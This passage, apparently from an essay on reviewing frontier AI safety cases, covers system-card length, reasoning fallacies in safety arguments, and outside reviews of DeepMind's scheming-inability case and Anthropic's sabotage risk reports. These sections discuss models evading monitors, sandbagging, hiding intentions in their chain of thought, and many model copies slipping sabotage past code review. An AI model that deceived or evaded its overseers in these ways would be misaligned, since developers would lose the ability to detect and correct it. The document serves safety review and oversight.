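The longest card came out 13 months after the first and is 2.6 times as long. The September card seems to be shorter, so the rise has not been steady, but one card is not enough to show that Anthropic has started shortening them. There is also more to read than the table shows, because Anthropic publishes separate risk reports, and its cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 both refer readers to one.

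The four-person team could read the 319-page card and still test 19 claims. Someone working alone for a 30-hour week would spend 21 hours reading, and the remaining nine would not be enough to finish a single test. Even the reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, who had already been through three similar cards, wrote that at 319 pages you have to "skip over various things".

OpenAI and Google publish less than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI does not produce the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic does, and he found the GPT-5.5 card stingy. He called Google's account of its Gemini 3 Pro tests a brief overview. He complained that Google often mentioned a test and said it had learned a lot, but withheld the result, though he found several instances of this in Anthropic's 150 pages too. A short card takes less time to read, but if it leaves out the results, a reviewer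 can't get past the third step of a challenge. Favoring companies only because their cards are shorter would therefore reward the ones that disclose least.

### Four cards in eight weeks

The review in the example takes four weeks, and a new model may arrive before it ends. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. A team that started the day a typical leader was released would report when that model had about three weeks left in the lead. One person doing the same four person-months of work would need about 17 weeks, by which time the lead would probably have changed hands twice.

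A reviewer doesn't have to finish within seven weeks, because people go on using a model after a rival overtakes it. The time between one company's releases matters more, and it can be shorter. In 2026 Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, with gaps of 12, 21 and 24 days. A four-week review of the first card would have ended on 25 June, 16 days after the second appeared. A team that spent four weeks on each card in turn would have finished all four in mid-September.

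Reviewers can save time by checking only what has changed. Mowshowitz says he now concentrates on areas of change, and Anthropic's own cards suit this approach. For example, the Claude Opus 5 card compares the model with Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions). This works well if somebody has properly tested the earlier assessment. Otherwise, any error in it carries over into the next model's assessment, and a reviewer reading the new card has no particular reason to look for it.

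The documents also change after publication. Anthropic corrected its Claude Opus 4.5 card in November 2025 because it had misreported which data from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1 it had used in training. The Claude Opus 4.6 card was out by 6 February 2026, but the sabotage risk report came out on 10 February. Reviewers have to record which version they read, and may have to start before all the evidence has arrived.

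*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Reviewers would thoroughly examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at intervals, and a major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Reviewers would not have to start again with every model, but the company would have to tell them promptly when a condition had changed.

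### Filter failure

In these calculations, the developer has no reason to write less, because the reviewers do the reading. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, describes the same problem in American regulation. When a federal agency drafts a rule, companies and campaign groups may send it comments. Wagner points out that they can send as much as they like and bear none of the agency's costs in processing it. She calls this "filter failure", a phrase she takes from the writer Clay Shirky. Courts of appeal, by contrast, restrict the pages, margins and even font size of lawyers' briefs.

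The law then adds to the volume. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a Yale Law Journal article, explains that an agency has to consider the comments it receives and that the courts also require it to reply to substantial ones. A party that leaves a point out may lose the right to raise it in court later, so its lawyers put in everything. As the record grows, poorly funded groups can no longer afford to read it and drop out. The agency loses the objections that helped it separate what mattered from what did not, and is left with a mass of technical material from one side and the threat of a lawsuit.

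Wagner calls the result "information capture". She argues that it can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the process, although some people do try. She cites a book by Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam which advised that when a company cannot legally withhold a damaging fact, the best tactic is to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material".

Much of the volume may be dispensable. In an interview that Wagner quotes, a trade association described comments on one set of proposals that took up about a foot and a half of shelf. When the dispute reached an appeal court with a page limit, the association cut its case to 100 pages, and it admitted that on some of the abandoned points "we were just whining". This is one anecdote, and a party may drop good arguments along with bad ones, but the association could tell the difference once it had to.

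Howard Learner, an environmental lawyer, accepted most of the diagnosis but thought the agencies and their critics were less helpless than it implied. In *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2011), he argued that agencies could manage their proceedings as trial judges do, by ordering the parties to keep to the issues that matter. He also wrote that good advocates with little money concentrate on the few points that will decide the matter, as experienced appeal lawyers do, rarely making more than three points in oral argument. They also find rich allies, such as the owners of nuclear plants who have sided with environmental groups in favour of stricter rules for coal.

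Learner's advice about picking the decisive points amounts to the screening in the dilution example, and it can also help reviewers of safety cases. But an advocate needs only one winning argument, whereas a safety reviewer who tests the three weakest-looking claims and finds nothing wrong has not shown that the rest are sound. Managing the proceedings also takes authority that some reviewers lack. A nuclear regulator can tell a company to resubmit its case, but an outside researcher who reviews an AI company's case by invitation can only ask the company to do so.

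Filter failure may be worse for safety cases than for the rules Wagner studied. In rulemaking, opponents can submit their own evidence if they can afford to, while a safety case normally has one author and no organised opposition. An AI company that publishes voluntarily can also respond to complaints about volume by publishing less. A rule that shifts more of the burden of long submissions onto the developer therefore also needs to specify what the developer must include.

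### Short cases that take longer to check

The effort needed to check a case also depends on how its parts connect. Wagner distinguishes the effort of processing a large amount of information from that of processing information that is dense, complex or badly organised, and a page count measures only the first.

A ten-page case with 20 assumptions can take longer to review than a list of 100 independent equipment checks. If each equipment check takes an hour, four reviewers can divide the list and finish in 25 hours each, and a mistake in one entry doesn't affect the other 99. In the ten-page case, any two assumptions might affect each other, so reviewers have to check 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) as well as the 20 assumptions themselves. At an hour each, that takes 210 hours, more than twice as long as the list. The work is also harder to divide, because whoever checks a pair has to understand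 both assumptions.

The pairs matter because two assumptions can each pass a test and still fail together. Suppose a developer has two safeguards against sabotage by a model, and each stops nine attempts in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt in 100 gets past both. But if both use the same small model to read the output, every attempt that fools one may also fool the other, in which case one in ten gets through. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still stop 90 per cent of attempts.

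In few real safety cases do all the assumptions depend on one another. If the developer lists the pairs that are linked, and there are 30 of them, the reviewers have 50 hours of work, plus any time they spend sampling the other 160 pairs for links the developer missed.

When a case is spread over several documents, reviewers also have to follow the links between them. Google DeepMind's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model did not reach any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its thresholds for dangerous abilities. Samadi explains that readers have to open a second document to learn how the company defines those levels and how it tested the model against them. A third document shows that some of the scores for competing models came from their developers rather than from Google's own tests. Samadi thinks a set of documents like this could be clearer than one long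 report if readers get a stable route through it.

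## How vague claims, buried assumptions and persuasive framing escape notice

Any estimate of how many claims a team can test assumes that its members will recognise a doubtful claim, which depends partly on how the claim is worded.

### Faulty reasoning in three published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available cases and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two team members read each case separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a joint list. They judged the form of the arguments rather than the safety of the systems.

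| Safety case | Pages read | Faults marked by reviewer A | Faults marked by reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across all European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The agreed totals count a fault once if both reviewers marked it, which implies that both found only eight of the 45. Part of the gap arose because the aircraft-spacing case used one weak inference repeatedly, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times while reviewer B marked every instance. But each reviewer also marked two ambiguous passages in that case, and they chose different ones. Passages that one careful reader found ambiguous seemed clear to the other, so a single reviewer would have missed a good deal.

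Three cases are too few to show how common such faults are, and two of the three were preliminary. The longest, on the waste store, had the fewest faults.

Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies to make a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight groups: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, irrelevant appeals, mathematical errors, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence, and misleading language. A reviewer identifies the kind of argument in a passage, then checks for the faults common to that kind. With statistical evidence, for example, the reviewer would check whether the sample was large enough and representative. Diversionary arguments contain so much irrelevant material that a reader may overlook a weakly supported claim, so the taxonomy treats some excess material as a fault in the reasoning. Greenwell and colleagues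 planned trials to test whether the taxonomy makes reviewers more accurate, but had not yet run them.

They also assumed that safety arguments contain no emotional appeals or wilful deception, and left out fallacies of both kinds. Two of the fallacies they dropped were "misleading accent", which distorts meaning through emphasis, and "style over substance". Strategic drafting often works through emphasis, so reviewers need to look for more than the 33 listed fallacies.

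### Six patterns and the questions that expose them

The sentences in the table below are invented. Each row can be read on its own, though most are about the language model that its developer tested on 20 simulated company networks.

| Pattern | As drafted | Question to ask | Rewrite that a reviewer could disprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | "Our safeguards are robust against misuse that could cause severe harm." | What result would have made you call them weak? | "Professional testers with two weeks will get answers to no more than 5 of the 500 requests in Appendix B. Each request, if carried out, could close a hospital for at least a day." |
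| No threshold or duration | "The model does not meaningfully help amateurs to attack companies." | How much help would make this false, and how long does the claim hold? | "For 12 months after release, amateurs using the model will break into at most 2 per cent of networks built to the specification in Appendix C." |
| Assumption as background | "Because the simulated networks reflect normal company defences, the model's failure to enter them shows that it cannot enter real ones." | Would the conclusion survive if the first half of the sentence were false? | "We assume that our networks are no harder to enter than real ones. This is false if professional testers enter a smaller share of ours than of their clients' networks in the same time." |
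| Inflated evidence | "Independent validation confirmed that the model cannot enter realistic networks." | Who did what, for how long and with what access? | "Two engineers from another department spent an afternoon rerunning our script with our prompts. The model entered none of the 20 networks." |
| Convenient baseline | "The new model is no riskier than the one it replaces." | What else could you have compared it with? | "Amateurs completed 30 of 100 attack exercises with the new model, 30 with the old one and 8 with only a search engine." |
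| Distant weak result | Page 12: "The model entered none of the 20 networks." Page 240: "With eight hours per network, it entered three." | Which result in the submission counts most against this claim? | "The model entered none of the 20 networks in an hour each, and three in eight hours each. We claim only that it cannot enter one within an hour." |

**Undefined terms.** Safeguards with almost any failure rate can be described as "robust". Readers supply their own meaning, usually a sensible one, without noticing. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to prevent this by defining each part of the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The pump is the device in a named design document, and routine use means following the user's guide to treat the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard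 is as low as reasonably practicable, according to the relevant guidance. That last definition still leaves room for judgement, so a reviewer should trace it through the guidance to something measurable.

The basic vocabulary of frontier AI safety cases is also vague. Feakins and colleagues quote an influential definition by Clymer and colleagues, in which a safety case is a rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm". A developer who copies that phrase into a top claim still has to say how unlikely the harm is and how much harm counts as significant.

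Putting a number in a claim can reveal that the evidence for it is too thin. Suppose the developer claims that amateurs using its model will break into at most 2 per cent of networks, and wants 95 per cent confidence in that figure. Even if no amateur breaks into any, the developer needs to test 149 networks, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. A test of 20 would be too small. If the claim is vague, the developer doesn't have to do this calculation, and a reviewer is less likely to notice that nobody has. The claim should also state how long it is meant to hold, because people find better ways to use a model after its release, and a claim that is true in March may be false by December.

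A clause that begins with "because", "given that" or "since" presents its content as settled. Readers focus on the main clause, and may accept the premise even if they dispute the conclusion. Many other assumptions are not stated at all. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* observes that many existing safety cases treat context as assumed knowledge and leave their assumptions implicit.

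The waste-store case did better. It argues that the store will meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years, and it assumes that anyone who digs into the store will use present-day technology or moderate improvements on it. Greenwell and colleagues found it hard to see how the case could have avoided that assumption, but they could object to it because it was written down.

**Inflated evidence.** Words such as "validated", "independent", "confirmed" and "conservative" are judgements about the evidence. A reader who accepts them has no reason to ask for the details. The aircraft-spacing case claimed sufficient direct evidence that the design of the flight-crew training was valid. Only one of its four supporting statements had any bearing on validity. The others said that various aspects of the training had been specified, which could also be true of a bad course.

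Greenwell and colleagues accept a claim like "We found no evidence of other hazards" if the safety case describes a search thorough enough to have found any. Otherwise, the claim is an argument from ignorance.

**Convenient baselines.** A comparison with the previous model does not show whether the previous model was safe. It can also conceal a gradual rise in risk. If a test cannot detect an increase of 10 per cent, eight successive models could each be 10 per cent riskier than the last and still pass as "no riskier". The eighth would then carry more than twice the original risk (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Comparisons are useful alongside an absolute limit. The waste-store case compared releases from the store with natural radioactivity, but it argued separately that the store met the regulator's limits.

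**Distant weak results.** Both statements in the last row of the table are accurate, so a reviewer who checks either one finds nothing wrong. The problem is that they are 228 pages apart. This differs from reporting only the favourable run, because the submission includes the unfavourable result and the developer can truthfully say so. Looking up every mention of the same test is an easy way to find both statements.

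The rewrites are longer, sound less confident, and give critics more to attack, which puts a developer who adopts them at a disadvantage to competitors who make vague claims. Reviewers who mark down precise cases for these reasons will receive fewer of them. Precision can also make a claim irrelevant. For example, "The model cannot enter a network within an hour" is easy to test, but real attackers can take longer, so the reviewer still has to ask whether the narrower claim supports the decision to release.

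### Leveson's objection to arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the task that authors are given, so better sentences would not fix it. In slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that someone can always construct an argument that a system is safe, and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people also tend to look for evidence that fits their goal and to interpret what they find to fit it, so an author who sets out to prove that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

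If she is right, an author who believes the system is safe will treat the one-hour result as the main finding and put the eight-hour result in the appendix as an oddity. Reviewers may come to share that belief. According to a colleague's summary in a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, Leveson has suggested that safety cases lead regulators to think like the people presenting the evidence, when they should be acting as adversaries.

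Leveson wants analysts to search for ways a system could cause an accident. She reports that people with no stake in a missile defence system used her method to look for ways it could launch by accident. They found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months, and in many of the scenarios every component worked as intended. This is good evidence that searching for danger can find problems, but it does not show that the people who wrote a safety case would have missed them, because she compares her method with other hazard analysis techniques and not with safety cases.

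Her use of the Nimrod accident is weaker. She states in the slides that the investigation primarily blamed the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave blamed one badly prepared case and wanted to keep the method.

Defenders of safety cases differ in how much of the criticism they accept. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of it as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write a safety case only after the system is finished, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015) concedes more in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

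Hawkins agrees with Leveson about much current practice but thinks a better process can fix it. In his method, the author writes the argument one layer at a time, and before starting the next layer, looks for ways the current one could be wrong and deals with them. Independent reviewers examine the result, and the team keeps updating the case once the system is in use. The author treats the top claim as something to investigate and must be willing to find that it fails. Hawkins illustrates the method with the insulin pump, but he does not test whether authors who use it find more faults than authors who do not. The author also remains the first person to look for objections, and may look hardest for those that are easy to answer.

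Other engineers doubt that the bias is any worse under safety cases. In the 2014 discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the people who approve designs in civil aviation do not suffer badly from it. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. The contributor saw no systematic bias among the assessors. These are impressions of respected colleagues, and bias is hard to see from inside a profession.

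A post in the same thread (2014) clearly states what the two sides disagree about. It describes Leveson as claiming that people are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is safe under a safety-case regime than under one that requires specific protective measures and checks them off. Testing this claim would require comparing how often similar systems were wrongly approved under each regime, which neither side does.

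Part of the dispute is also about terminology. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe and calls the broader category "assurance cases". Her criticism is hardly aimed at documents written mainly to find out how a system could fail, which are close to what Hawkins proposes. The replies to her are therefore more convincing against her proposed solution than against her account of the problem. Regulators can keep safety cases, but they should not rely on the person arguing for safety to find the objections.

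The argument already extends to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Greenblatt criticises safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" (effects on how people reason) and wants developers to focus on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, from the start of development. That answer does not cover AI safety cases that focus on release, when the pressure to find the system safe is greatest.

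### Experiments on deliberate complexity

An honest author might mislead readers because of confirmation bias. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested experimentally what people do when they benefit from being hard to understand but are not allowed to lie.

The researchers recruited 294 people and put them in random pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 10, and the other, the receiver, had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high guesses, so a low number was bad news for the sender. Senders could not change the number, but they chose a report length from 1 to 20, and a computer generated that many figures, between −10 and 10, that added up to the secret number. The receiver could therefore get anything from the number itself to 20 figures to add up in 60 seconds. After each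 round, both players learned the number, the report length and the guess.

In theory, senders should not gain from complexity. If receivers assume that a complicated report means a low number, a sender with a 10 will report it plainly. The highest number left among the complicated reports is then a 9, so senders with a 9 have a reason to report plainly too. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain from reporting plainly.

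The players behaved differently. When the number was 1 or 2, senders chose a report of 15 or more figures over 72 per cent of the time, and usually chose the maximum of 20. When the number was 9 or 10, they chose five figures or fewer at a similar rate. For numbers in the middle, they still chose long reports about a third of the time.

This worked because receivers guessed too high, by an average of 1.2 when the number was 1 and 0.9 when it was 2. Repeated feedback did not stop the senders, and those with a 1 used more complexity as the 30 rounds went on. In *Is No News Perceived as Bad News?*, an earlier experiment by the same researchers, senders could withhold the number, and they tended to reveal good news and hold back bad news. Feedback made withholding less effective but did not do the same for complexity, so people seem to learn to distrust silence more easily than a complicated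 answer.

The receivers were more suspicious of complicated reports in general than they needed to be, but they weren't suspicious enough when judging a particular one. When Jin and colleagues asked them after the game what the average number behind the longest reports had been, they said about 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and their guesses for such reports during the game had averaged 4.2.

Overconfidence may explain the difference. A receiver might add up 20 figures in a hurry and get 7. Senders whose number is 7 rarely present it as 20 figures, so the receiver should suspect a mistake in the addition, but someone who trusts their own arithmetic will guess 7. About a third of the 160 people who took a separate addition test overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. A model that included this overconfidence predicted the receivers' guesses much better than one that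 included only naivety about the senders' motives.

This suggests that distrusting complicated documents in general does little to protect a safety reviewer from being misled. A reviewer who believes that developers bury bad news can still be too sure of having understood a particular passage. To address that error, two people can separately work out what the passage claims and then compare their answers. This would also have caught the ambiguous passages that only one of Greenwell's reviewers noticed.

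The experiment differs greatly from a safety review. Its participants were 25 or younger, had one minute and could not ask questions, whereas reviewers are trained, have days or weeks, and can demand an explanation. Senders also had only one tool, and could not use vague words, omit a result or choose a flattering comparison. Jin and colleagues say further research is needed to show whether overconfidence also affects readers of difficult language or vague messages.

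### What company reports can add

Company reports are a good place to look for the same behaviour outside the laboratory, because companies have to publish them and often want to soften the contents. According to press figures that Jin and colleagues cite, the average annual report that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. The Commission sets no limit on length, and General Electric's report for 2014 had 103,484 words on 257 pages.

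However, word counts do not measure how hard a report is to read or show why it is long. A company with a bad year may write more to confuse investors or because it has more to explain. Large companies have more businesses to describe, and new rules add material whatever the results. Jin and colleagues therefore ran their experiment in a laboratory, where complexity had only a strategic purpose. They also cite Célérier and Vallée, who found that banks charged more for more complex retail investment products. That finding is consistent with deliberate obfuscation, but it concerns how products are designed, not how reports are written.

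A regulator could calculate a readability score for every safety case, but it couldn't tell from a low score alone whether the subject was difficult, the writing was poor or the developer had something to hide.

### Inferring intent from wording

Wording alone seldom reveals a motive. In the experiment, nobody needed a complicated report, and senders with high numbers would have earned more by reporting them plainly. Yet in the first half of the game, they used long reports for about one in ten high numbers. Some may have misunderstood the rules. A receiver who treated every long report as an attempt to deceive would have wrongly accused some senders. That assumption would be wrong more often in a safety case, where much of the complexity is necessary.

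Reviewers can often judge whether vague wording is deliberate better by comparing passages than by reading a single sentence. If a developer gives figures for every favourable result and adjectives for every unfavourable one, the pattern is probably not chance. An earlier draft that said "three of 20" where the final version says "rarely" is stronger evidence, though an editor may have made the change to save space. Haddon-Cave was running an official inquiry into BAE Systems' conduct, so he could conclude that the company had deliberately kept quiet about its open hazards. Few reviewers of a safety case will have comparable access.

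A rule could require every main claim in a safety case to state a threshold and a time period, and to name the result in the submission that counts most against it. A reviewer could check for these and return the document if any are missing, without judging the author's honesty. An author who left them out by accident could add them without having to answer an accusation. The rule would not uncover a test that the developer never mentioned.

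The rule could also require reviewers to read any term left undefined in the sense least favourable to the developer. They would then take "robust" to mean the weakest safeguards the word could describe, so any developer with better safeguards would have a reason to give the figure. The receivers in the experiment failed to create this incentive on their own.

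## An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, step by step

In April 2026, a team of outside reviewers published its findings on Google DeepMind's safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind had presented the case in May 2025, in a paper on testing models for stealth and situational awareness. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

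The review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applies a method co-developed by Robin Bloomfield, who also co-wrote the review. So some of its criticisms are about departures from a format that DeepMind may never have meant to follow.

### The two branches of the argument

In one branch of the argument, DeepMind claims that a model with unintended aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness means that the model knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. In the other branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

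If both branches hold, the conclusion follows. It would still follow if the model turned out to have one of the abilities, as long as it lacked the other. The reviewers objected that one ability may be enough. A model with no situational awareness could find the facts it needs in its prompt, and a model with no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommended that DeepMind show the model lacks both. Even that would not address sandbagging, because a model that deliberately does badly in tests could appear to lack both abilities.

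DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but it also depends on how closely people watch the model. If they don't watch closely, the model can avoid being caught without great stealth.

### What the reviewers did in three months

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts. These notes already contained many of the criticisms they later published, and the members with more experience of AI testing and safety engineering spotted more. The team then checked the scope of the case, modelled the system, identified ways it could lead to harm, checked the logic, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

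The team had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the top claim before the project started, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review does not report any comments from DeepMind or any change to the case. The reviewers write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead they spent time building substitutes for it.

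| What the reviewers needed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | None in the safety case. Another DeepMind paper has "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the threshold to society | Set their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident |
| The meaning of "internal deployment" | No list of teams, uses or oversight arrangements | Considered both DeepMind alone and the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
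| The boundary of the system | In effect, a language model with human oversight around it | Drew up a model with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers |
| The purpose of the case | Unclear | Judged it as support for a decision to deploy |

The last row affects the verdict as much as the definitions do. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to make a decision. A safety case used to decide on deployment should have a structured log of hazards, a target for acceptable risk and an estimate of the remaining risk, and this one has none of them. These omissions would matter much less in a research paper.

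Modelling the system led to a more specific criticism. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the 11 components, the language model. In deployment, a memory store could let the model learn about its surroundings over many sessions. Software that chains small, harmless-looking steps together could also hide a plan, even if the model weren't very stealthy.

The reviewers also described routes to severe harm that require neither ability. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the changes, and an ordinary variation in load brings down Google Cloud for major customers. The reviewers called this moderately plausible but did not give a probability.

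The top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is not limited to scheming. DeepMind could reply that such a mistake is not scheming, and most of its paper is about harm from scheming. But the reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

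### Can humans under ordinary oversight cause severe harm?

That assumption depends on a premise about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." DeepMind reasons from this that if ordinary checks stop all but the stealthiest employees, and a company checks its AI agents at least as well, an agent would need similar stealth to get past them.

DeepMind labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper. The closest support was a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. Someone who read only the diagram would assume that DeepMind had done an analysis.

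The reviewers then searched for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases a single change got through the ordinary checks even though nobody had skilfully concealed it.

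Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as severe harm under their definition. But one example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, so the premise is false if taken literally.

An argument about scheming needs the narrower claim that people who try to cause severe harm will fail unless they are exceptionally stealthy. Accidents are weaker evidence against that claim. CrowdStrike's engineers were not trying to cause an outage, so the accident does not show whether a saboteur would have succeeded. A saboteur has to find a weak point and keep quiet about it, and colleagues may notice odd questions or unusual access. Software companies also release huge numbers of updates, and very few of those updates do damage on this scale.

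The accidents are still useful evidence, because checks that miss an honest mistake will probably also miss a deliberate one that looks the same. A saboteur can also put the mistake where it will do the most damage, and try again if it fails. Suppose code reviewers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous changes and take each one for an honest error. Someone who submits 69 of them has an even chance of getting at least one through (0.99^69 ≈ 0.50). A human engineer would probably be fired long before that, but many copies of an AI model could submit 69 changes between them in a short time. DeepMind had acknowledged that AI agents may have more opportunities than people to cause harm, and so need less stealth.

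A case of deliberate concealment would be a better test. The reviewers mention one, Société Générale, but only in an appendix and without details. In 2008 the French bank announced a loss of about €4.9 billion, well above the reviewers' threshold, after a trader had hidden unauthorised positions from his managers. DeepMind could still reply that he must have been exceptionally good at hiding. The reviewers say this case did not involve top-level stealth, but neither side can settle the point because DeepMind never defined that level precisely.

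DeepMind could fix the premise by limiting it to deliberate sabotage in a named setting with named checks. The company would then need evidence that those checks work against someone trying to get past them.

### The verdicts on the evidence

For each claim about the tests, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the answers on a five-step scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

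| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on DeepMind's tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The tests reflect the ability in question | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The safety case depends on the claim in the bottom row, which has the weakest support. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests use the same kind of puzzle, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven.

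The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. A third test measured whether models could sway people's decisions unnoticed, and they succeeded 35 to 56 per cent of the time. That result does little to support a claim that models are incapable, though the reviewers thought the test was more about persuasion than stealth.

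These grades are judgements, and the reviewers chose not to report numerical estimates because the inputs would have been too subjective. The two graders found that grading made them think carefully about the evidence, but the results were not directly useful. In their account, they do not mention running any of the tests, although DeepMind had made them public. The fourth step of a challenge, testing the evidence, was therefore mostly a review of written material.

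The reviewers also applied a very high standard. In one counter-case, they write that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this for conventional safety-critical systems through external testing alone. No frontier AI developer could meet that standard with behavioural tests. The reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

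The reviewers also thought the case unusually explicit for a public justification of a frontier model, and praised its clear structure and DeepMind's openness about its weaknesses. DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 objections they listed to the case's logic. Because such openness can add to the list, the number of objections is a poor way to compare one developer's case with another's.

The review came too late to influence the original use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but the review appeared 11 months after the paper.

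### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about risk with the company's cooperation. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that harmful actions taken by Anthropic's models on their own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The later reports covered Claude Opus 4.6.

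| METR's review | Subject | Review began | METR's view of the conclusion | Changes to METR's list of issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025 | Agreed | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues after Anthropic's revisions |
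| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Removed 1 significant and 1 minor issue in anticipation of revisions |

For the first review, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from Anthropic's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked the company to confirm. METR wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one employee before publishing the review.

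The checklist led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before responding. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader of the public report could have questioned the claim but not checked it, because only Anthropic knew how it had trained the model.

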